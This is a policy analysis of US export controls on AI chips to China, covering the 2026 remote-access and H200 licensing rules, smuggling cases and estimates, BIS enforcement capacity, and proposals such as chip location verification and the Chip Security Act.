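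A company can split its computing across sites when it runs models, because ten sites can each run their own copy and hardly need to communicate. It could also use them for the many small experiments that come before a large training run. Splitting therefore remains a serious weakness unless BIS starts to count each customer's rentals across all providers, which would require the providers to report them.

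Lawyers have raised doubts about the rule's legal basis. For nearly eighteen years, BIS held that this service was not subject to its rules, and companies built data centers on that understanding. Morrison Foerster says BIS has now made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators that relied on the old opinions may be unsure whether they could still face penalties for rentals from before November.

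The drafting was also unusual. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations on the role of the Treasury and the National Security Council: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may be more a sign of rivalry in Washington than a legal matter, since BIS issued the text under its own authority.

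BIS has a fairly good argument on the main legal point. The rule controls chips, and the Export Control Reform Act plainly allows BIS to control what foreigners do with American chips. The act also exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS went beyond the act altogether. BIS's argument is weaker when a chip has been in the same rack since 2024 and only the customer has changed.

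Cloud companies object to losing business. Suppose the Malaysian operator charges $2.50 an hour for each chip. It could avoid needing a licence by cutting the rental from 1,000 chips to 757, which would lose it about $5.3 million a year unless another customer rented the other 243. It could bear that loss, but an operator that built a whole data center for one Chinese tenant can't make such a small adjustment.

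An operator can cut off a tenant's remote access in an afternoon, but nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. Officials who mainly want customers to depend on American technology therefore have a reason to allow rentals. But a tenant that is cut off keeps the models it has trained. For officials trying to slow Chinese AI, a rental that lasts through one training run may therefore do as much damage as a sale.

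BIS defended the rule as consistent with its controls on shipping chips. This argument is convincing for large rentals, because the Singapore subsidiary's Chinese parent would otherwise get remote access to chips it could not import.

The exception for recommender systems may be the hardest part to enforce, because ByteDance both recommends videos and develops language models, and it can use the same chips for both. According to CSIS's figures, ByteDance was leasing 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, enough for several hundred thousand H200s. If it used a tenth of those chips to recommend videos, the exception would cover tens of thousands of chips, far more than the threshold of 758.

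To apply the exception, an operator has to know what its customer is running, but the company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said a cloud provider could not see this. The operator can ask the customer for a written promise. It could also reserve separate machines for recommendation systems and monitor their power use and network traffic, which may look different when the customer trains a large language model. This monitoring costs money, and a customer with trade secrets may refuse it.

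Without the exception, BIS would have had to justify interrupting shopping apps and video feeds across Southeast Asia, even though it had not claimed that doing so would bring any benefit. A narrower exception could have kept those services running by covering only a capped number of machines used solely for them.

### A new law and customer checks

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS explicit power to require licences for remote access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill's definition of remote access starts with access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction, according to Congress Docket's summary in *Remote Access Security Act*.

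This is broader than section 744.24. The access itself would be subject to control, so BIS would not need to find a shipment or a change of use. The power would extend to foreign customers from any country, to controlled goods other than AI chips, and to machines inside the United States. BIS wrote section 744.24 for exports, reexports and transfers to "overseas data centers", which do not include moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents that chip would seem to fall outside the rule.

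A statute would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority, and a later administration could not repeal it with a notice in the Federal Register. BIS would still have to make the hard choices about which customers and uses to restrict and where to set the threshold. Cloud companies might reasonably worry about how broad the power is, because almost every large cloud service has foreign customers and some controlled equipment.

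The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still in committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's page of the same name. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate bill, also with that name, in December 2025. If the Senate does not pass the House bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The November rule has made the bill less urgent, though the lopsided House vote suggests that a new version would have a good chance of passing the House.

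In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a milder approach that would not have required export licences. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and who owned them, much as banks do. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Two executive orders provided the legal basis for this proposal. President Trump signed the first, on customer identification, in January 2021, and President Biden signed the second, which added the reporting of AI training, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposal. This removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement, the part that concerned AI most directly, but not for the identification requirement.

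Identification rules would not stop a rental by themselves, but they could help officials detect a customer that splits its rentals among providers. If ten providers all had to report their large foreign customers, officials could add up the contracts and notice that one Chinese company had rented 7,000 chips in lots of 700. The 2024 proposal would not have covered the Malaysian operator, because it is neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American provider's services. But the operator needs new chips, so BIS could make regular reports on its customers a condition of each chip licence.

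## Selling under conditions: licences for China in 2026

A government that wants neither a ban nor free trade can allow the sale of a limited number of older chips to buyers who accept conditions. The United States has tried this with China since 15 January 2026, when BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. By late November BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese companies, but Beijing was holding up most of the imports and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

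### What an exporter has to prove

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads data from its memory. It matters most for running finished models, because the chip has to read the model's weights for roughly every word the model writes. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 69 times a second, which limits it to about 69 words a second for one user, however fast it calculates. Nvidia's earlier H20 calculated slowly but was good at running models because it had nearly as much bandwidth as the H200.

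BIS set both limits just above chips that were already on sale. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips exceed both limits. According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new chip for China to fit under the limits.

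To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- US customers will not wait longer for any of its advanced chips, and factories will not divert capacity from US orders
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received since its launch, measured in TPP
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and no military user or company on the Entity List will get remote access to them
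- the buyer screens its own customers and guards the chips
- an independent laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States

The exporter must also give BIS a list of any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is in one of them.

BIS can check the test results fairly easily. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale, and it only has to measure whether the chip performs as the application says. The promise about factories is much harder to check, because it depends on what they would have made otherwise. In November 2025 Nvidia said chip manufacturing was one of the constraints on its supply, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. The H200 and the Blackwell chips come from closely related production processes, so a factory making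 H200s for China could probably have made newer chips for American customers instead.

One licence condition applies to buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do. They must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing any model it trains on H200s, although it has built much of its reputation on open models. BIS would notice a published model but would have trouble proving which chips it was trained on.

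The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If the Chinese parent in the Malaysian transaction wanted 1,000 H200s, its choice of route would therefore change its chances:

| Route for the 1,000 chips | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Parent buys them for use in China, shipped from the US after testing | Case by case, if the exporter certifies the conditions |
| Parent buys them for use in China, shipped directly from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
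| Singapore subsidiary buys them for use in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| Singapore subsidiary rents them from the Malaysian operator | Case by case, under the remote-access rule |

BIS is more willing to consider exports of the chips to a company in Shanghai than to the same company's office in Singapore, where US officials could probably inspect them more easily. BIS did not explain why, but it may have written the rule simply to carry out a presidential promise about sales to China.

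### How tight is the 50 percent cap?

On the earlier estimate that Nvidia has sold about two million H200s in the United States, the cap would allow a million for China:

2,000,000 × 15,832 × 0.5 ≈ 15.8 billion TPP

A million H200s for China could be a small amount compared with US purchases but a large one compared with China's own production. Suppose US customers have also bought four million of Nvidia's newer GB300s, at a TPP of 60,000 each. Their chips would then total about 272 billion TPP, and China's H200s would equal less than 6 percent of that. If Chinese factories have supplied a million chips with half the H200's computing power, or 7.9 billion TPP in total, the imports would triple China's supply. An official who wants Americans to stay far ahead could accept this cap, but one who wants to slow Chinese AI would find it very loose.

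The cap will probably become more restrictive over time. China's allowance depends on how many H200s US customers have received, and that number will barely grow because those customers have largely moved on to newer chips. The rule has no annual quota, so the cap works more like a lifetime limit for each product. A government that wanted to restrict China's total computing power would do better to set one yearly limit across all types of chip.

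It is not entirely clear whose exports count towards the cap. BIS refers to all exports of the product to China and Macau, while the law firm Covington (2026) describes the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license". If each licence had its own cap, three distributors could each export up to half the US total, and China could receive one and a half times as many chips as the United States. BIS's wording supports a single cap on all exports, but a distributor may not know how many chips its competitors have sold.

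### Charging for access to China

The US government had already tried to make money from licences. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. The government published no regulation setting out the terms. It gained little from the deal, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, 15 percent of which would be about $7.5 million.

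The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. If no company can get a licence without agreeing to pay a share of later sales, that payment is hard to distinguish from such a fee, though officials could argue that it is not a charge for processing. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the exporter used the port. A percentage of chip revenue has the same defect, since reviewing an application for 10,000 chips does not cost ten times as much as reviewing one for 1,000.

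Defenders could argue that the payments are voluntary. Courts may never rule on that argument, because the companies best placed to sue wanted the deal.

When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he asked for a 25 percent share. This time the government collected the money as an import duty. A proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, exempting imports that help build up the American technology supply chain. The H200 comes from Taiwan, and the new licensing policy requires chips for China to be tested in the United States and exported from there. They would therefore presumably incur the duty on their way to the laboratory, as Covington points out. If each chip has a customs value of $25,000, the importer of 1,000 H200s owes $6.25 million.

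The duty has a stronger legal basis than the H20 deal, because Congress has let presidents restrict imports on national security grounds since 1962. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, since the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it and most chips that stay are exempt. The government could reply that the constitutional ban on export taxes protects goods exported from the states, and that a chip from Taiwan does not become an American export by spending a few days in a US laboratory.

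Even a lawful charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If every chip that BIS approved by May 2026 had been imported at $25,000, the duty would have raised $5.5 billion. A charge also makes it harder to persuade allies that Washington refuses sales for security reasons, because they have seen it withdraw a refusal in return for payment.

### Approved, shipped and admitted

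On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential licensing records that show how BIS used the policy. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

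The committee highlighted four recipients, whose numbers appear in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026):

| Recipient | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu, a search and AI company | 43,000 |
| BYD, a car maker | 4,000 |

All four companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approvals. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". The article adds that some recipients joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, but Tencent, the largest of the four, was already on it. Because the January rule excludes military end users, Tencent's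 listing should have prompted questions about whether it was one.

The bank analyst Stacy Rasgon defended BIS for approving only about one in four of the chips requested. That figure is weak evidence of strictness, because applicants can ask for more than they expect to get. Nvidia requested 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone, and BIS approved a third as many for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Requests totalled more than three million chips, while the approvals would have fitted under a cap of one million.

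The details of the applications are more worrying. According to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", so officials could not use the ratings to identify which buyers needed a closer look. Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as fake and as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had found empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Neither company replied to questions from CNBC. Mast discussed what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to them, but did not say that it had.

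An approval only permits shipment, and BIS's summary of 11 May still listed the licensed chips as not shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be about 70,000 to 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved.

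China's own import restrictions explain much of the gap. In January Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research, according to Covington. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported a partial relaxation that would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s to train models. The total might be below 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running models.

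By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips would be worth at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

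On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions, the pressure in Washington and the need for factory capacity elsewhere could all have contributed. Nvidia could easily afford to stop, since the licensed sales made up about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion total revenue for the quarter.

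Nvidia continued to do business in China despite the halt. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of its revenue in the same quarter, or $11 billion, and the licensed chips accounted for less than a quarter of that. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules. These cards do not count towards the 50 percent cap. If each has a TPP just under 4,800, three million of them have as much total computing power as about 910,000 H200s, although so many small cards are much harder to use together for training.

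### Should the United States sell at all?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling. In April he said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Advocates argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, and that each sale takes a customer and some research money away from Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar case for the H20 in July 2025, telling CNBC that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

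Nvidia stood to profit from the sales. Its general counsel led a $10 million lobbying campaign and spoke to officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). The argument may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to look for support from people who would not profit.

Opponents of the sales include McGuire, Mast and Moolenaar. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, also attacked the approvals, so the criticism comes from both parties. The opponents argue that Chinese companies have good engineers and enough money but too little computing power, and that every chip sold eases the shortage.

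Chinese developers have said much the same. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of the team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

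The main factual question is whether Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make. Suppose they can produce a million chips a year and Chinese customers want two million. If American companies sell 500,000, the shortage falls by half, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still sell their whole million. If customers wanted only a million chips, however, each American chip would replace a Chinese one.

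Prices suggest that China is short of chips. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's import restrictions and the risk of smuggling probably explain some of that increase. But customers would be unlikely to pay so much if they could get enough comparable Chinese chips, so in the short run most H200 sales would add to China's computing power.

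Advocates of selling can still point to the long-run risk that a captive market would help Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner. Beijing's behaviour supports this argument, because it would have little reason to keep out chips that its companies badly want unless it thought imports would hold back its chipmakers.

But if Beijing decides which American chips come in, it can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does. Under the arrangement reported in July, Chinese companies could use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and were to favour Chinese chips for running models. The United States would then ease China's shortage of training chips, which matters most for frontier AI, while Huawei kept much of its protected market. Nvidia would still gain something, since the people who train the models would keep using its software.

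How much training this allows depends on how many chips arrive. If a company got 40 percent of the theoretical 8-bit speed from 150,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for Tencent, it could repeat Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, in about seven weeks. With 10,000 H200s, roughly what several Chinese companies received, the same run would take two years.

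## Finding diversion and checking how chips are used

A buyer can promise to keep its chips in Malaysia, and a cloud company can promise to turn away military customers. BIS must then check whether they keep their promises, usually in a country where it has no police powers.

### What an enforcer can observe

Customs officers can see a shipment's first destination, so a rule that restricts exports to certain countries is fairly easy to enforce at the first border. But if a crate of H200s goes lawfully to Malaysia and somebody sends it on a month later, the original exporter may not know. BIS learns of the second shipment only if Malaysian customs officers notice it or somebody looks for the chips.

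For rules based on ownership, officials can consult company registers, but they may miss an owner who holds shares through somebody else.

Inspectors can also visit the building. Each chip has a serial number, so they don't need to count them all. Suppose 1,000 of the Malaysian operator's 10,000 chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 30 picked at random. The chance that all 30 are there is only about 4 percent:

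0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

If only 50 chips are missing, the same check fails to detect the loss 86 percent of the time. Sampling is good at detecting large losses, provided the inspector picks the chips and the operator has no time to borrow replacements.

Electricity use is a rougher guide. The 10,000 chips draw up to 7 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling roughly double that. An operator that claims to run all of them but buys only enough power for half should have to explain the difference. A shortfall of a tenth proves little, because idle chips draw less power.

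None of these checks would expose an unlicensed rental. If the operator rents 1,000 chips to the Singapore subsidiary without the licence that the November data center rule requires, every chip stays in its rack and keeps drawing power. Evidence of the rental is in contracts, invoices and login records, most of which the operator holds.

Finding out what a customer is computing is even harder. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while chips running a public chatbot are busiest when people are awake. An operator can often tell these patterns apart but may not be able to tell whether the model being trained will recommend videos or write software.

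### A prosecution and an investigation

The largest American prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with diverting servers to China through Southeast Asia. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to one intermediary, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

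The size of the orders was a clue. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the reported buyer as a Bangkok company. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors also allege that the intermediary had no room to store or use what it bought. These remain allegations, but in a much smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global admitted its part in a plea deal covering 1,776 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

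The Megaspeed investigation, which has produced no charges against the company, shows how hard it can be even to locate chips. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and local police inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site. The US Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

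Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Grunewald notes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said it "counted every one".

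Megaspeed denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke local laws, but released the company's former chief executive after finding no basis for prosecution. The separate allegation about $7.5 billion of chips comes from two people who know that executive. They put the number of chips at about 240,000, and it is unclear how many of those Megaspeed bought.

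Journalists at Bloomberg also traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Chinese data center back to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. A find like this is good evidence that a restricted rack reached China, but it does not show who knew where the rack was going.

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, so a Chinese customer was not proof of a breach, and investigators had to find the hardware.

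### Estimates of the chips diverted to China

Researchers estimate the total by extrapolating from known cases. An influential early estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

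CNAS estimated how much smuggling added to China's training capacity by running a simulation thousands of times with different guesses for unknowns, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It based these guesses on press reports where it could. The median estimate was that smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but the range was 1 to 40 percent. CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warned that sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

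In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The 660,000 figure is also about three quarters of the number of chips BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one using evidence from the exporting side and the other from the Chinese side. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by what each might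 sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess was 25 percent, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The total number of smuggled chips would be ten times the known number if the share were 10 percent, and 1.25 times if it were 80 percent.

Nearly nine tenths of the known chips also come from two unproven cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100 equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000). If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the known total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution fall to zero.

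A higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It appears in Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published on 4 December, which takes it from an article the firm published three weeks earlier. There, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, attribute it to the firm's Accelerator Model, a commercial product that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. They give no range or period for the figure. At about 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, it would equal roughly 1.1 million H100s:

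1,500,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1,070,000

Nanos and colleagues offer some public evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap comes from recording methods rather than diversion, because China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers.

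Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, far more than an ordinary server costs. The firm estimates that suspicious trade in 2026 totals at least about $11 billion. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be 220,000 chips. But customs statistics do not identify the chips inside a server, so some of these imports may have been legal.

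| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Not stated | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.1 million H100s | Not stated |

The estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS and both relied on many of the same news reports. Still, the indictments, market listings and trade figures would be hard to explain if only a few thousand chips had got through. None of the three totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

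### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of $235 million in the 2026 fiscal year and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to Congress in July, gives the figures for its enforcement unit:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
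| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). At one point, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than BIS's whole enforcement budget for 2026.

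These officials carry out end-use checks, which are visits to establish whether a buyer is genuine and has the goods where it said they would be. In the early 2020s BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. According to *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom* (Azhar, 2026), Nvidia sold nearly 14 million of its leading AI chips in the five years to 2026, including sales within the United States. That is about 2.8 million a year. If half went abroad, there would be 56,000 new chips a year for each of the 25 overseas officials, and 900 to 1,400 for each check even if BIS checked only chips.

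Most AI chips are in large data centers, which makes the task more manageable than these ratios suggest. One visit to the Malaysian operator can cover 10,000 chips. Choosing whom to visit and following up are harder. Commerce OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments for checks, recorded the results and completed action against suspected violators. Hiring more inspectors would not by itself fix these weaknesses.

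Penalties have risen much faster than staff. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Large fines probably make established manufacturers more careful, but they do little to deter a front company that can close overnight. Kessler also said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, so any new source of alerts will add to the backlog unless BIS can sort the alerts.

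### Location verification

A chip can help to prove where it is. In the simplest design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds limits how far away the chip can be:

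0.005 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds is therefore not in mainland China, as long as nobody has extracted its key.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one, because the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't reply may be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or broken. If 1 percent of 1.4 million exported chips failed to reply in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 14,000 false alarms to sort through. The test also misses remote use, since a chip in Malaysia passes every time even if a Chinese customer is renting it.

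CNAS proposed that owners periodically prove that their chips are not in China, and that BIS make this a condition of licences. This version would do little harm to privacy, because owners could prove this without disclosing a chip's exact location or what it is computing.

The security objection is more serious, because any function added to a chip's software gives attackers something to exploit, and foreign buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location could also be switched off remotely. China's internet regulator has demanded answers about possible American backdoors in chips, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). A location check does not require an off switch, but a buyer who distrusts Washington may not believe that. Officials who want other countries to depend on American chips have to take this suspicion seriously even if it is unfounded.

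The feasibility of chip tracking is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports them, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Foster is probably right that tracking is feasible, because the timing principle is simple, but nobody has shown how reliable such checks would be across millions of chips.

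### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of enactment, so that officials could verify whether anyone had diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

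Commerce could choose location signals, on-site audits or companies' own statements, so the mechanism need not be built into the chip. These options differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler can easily sign a false statement. The bill also limits the duty to techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so chipmakers could argue for the weakest option.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when it should require random or short-notice ones. The sampling example above supports this, because an operator that knows the date can arrange for the missing chips to be there. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. Chips exported in the meantime might never get a mechanism that required new hardware.

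In mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

### Reports from data centers and sellers

BIS could also require companies to report what they hold and whom they serve. The November rule already imposes reporting and due-diligence conditions on operators that rely on its exemption for recommender systems, according to EconoTimes. CNAS suggested going further by requiring notice to BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner.

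Reports are useful mainly because officials can compare them. If Nvidia records selling 10,000 chips to an operator and the operator lists all 10,000, but its electricity bill covers only enough power to run 5,000, officials should inspect the site. Reports on customers are also the most direct way to find unlicensed rentals, which inspections and location signals miss. But operators can leave customers out, and even an honest operator may not know who is buying through a reseller.

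Customers will object to disclosing their computing needs, which can reveal unreleased products. Host governments may dislike their companies reporting on clients to a foreign agency, and local privacy law may forbid some of this reporting. The paperwork is also harder for a small operator to handle than for Microsoft.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses instead on shipping. It proposes certified distributors, pre-approved shipping companies and digital waybills that are harder to forge than paper ones. These measures would secure a chip on its way to Malaysia, for example, but would not control what happened to it two years later.

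### Rewards for informants

An employee may know things that no inspector can see, such as who really owns a customer or what the sales manager suspected. This evidence matters most for end-use controls, where BIS usually has to show what the exporter knew.

CNAS recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in a recent export case, and the reward at those rates would have been between $25 million and $76 million. The securities programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar programme for export violations. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens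 sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

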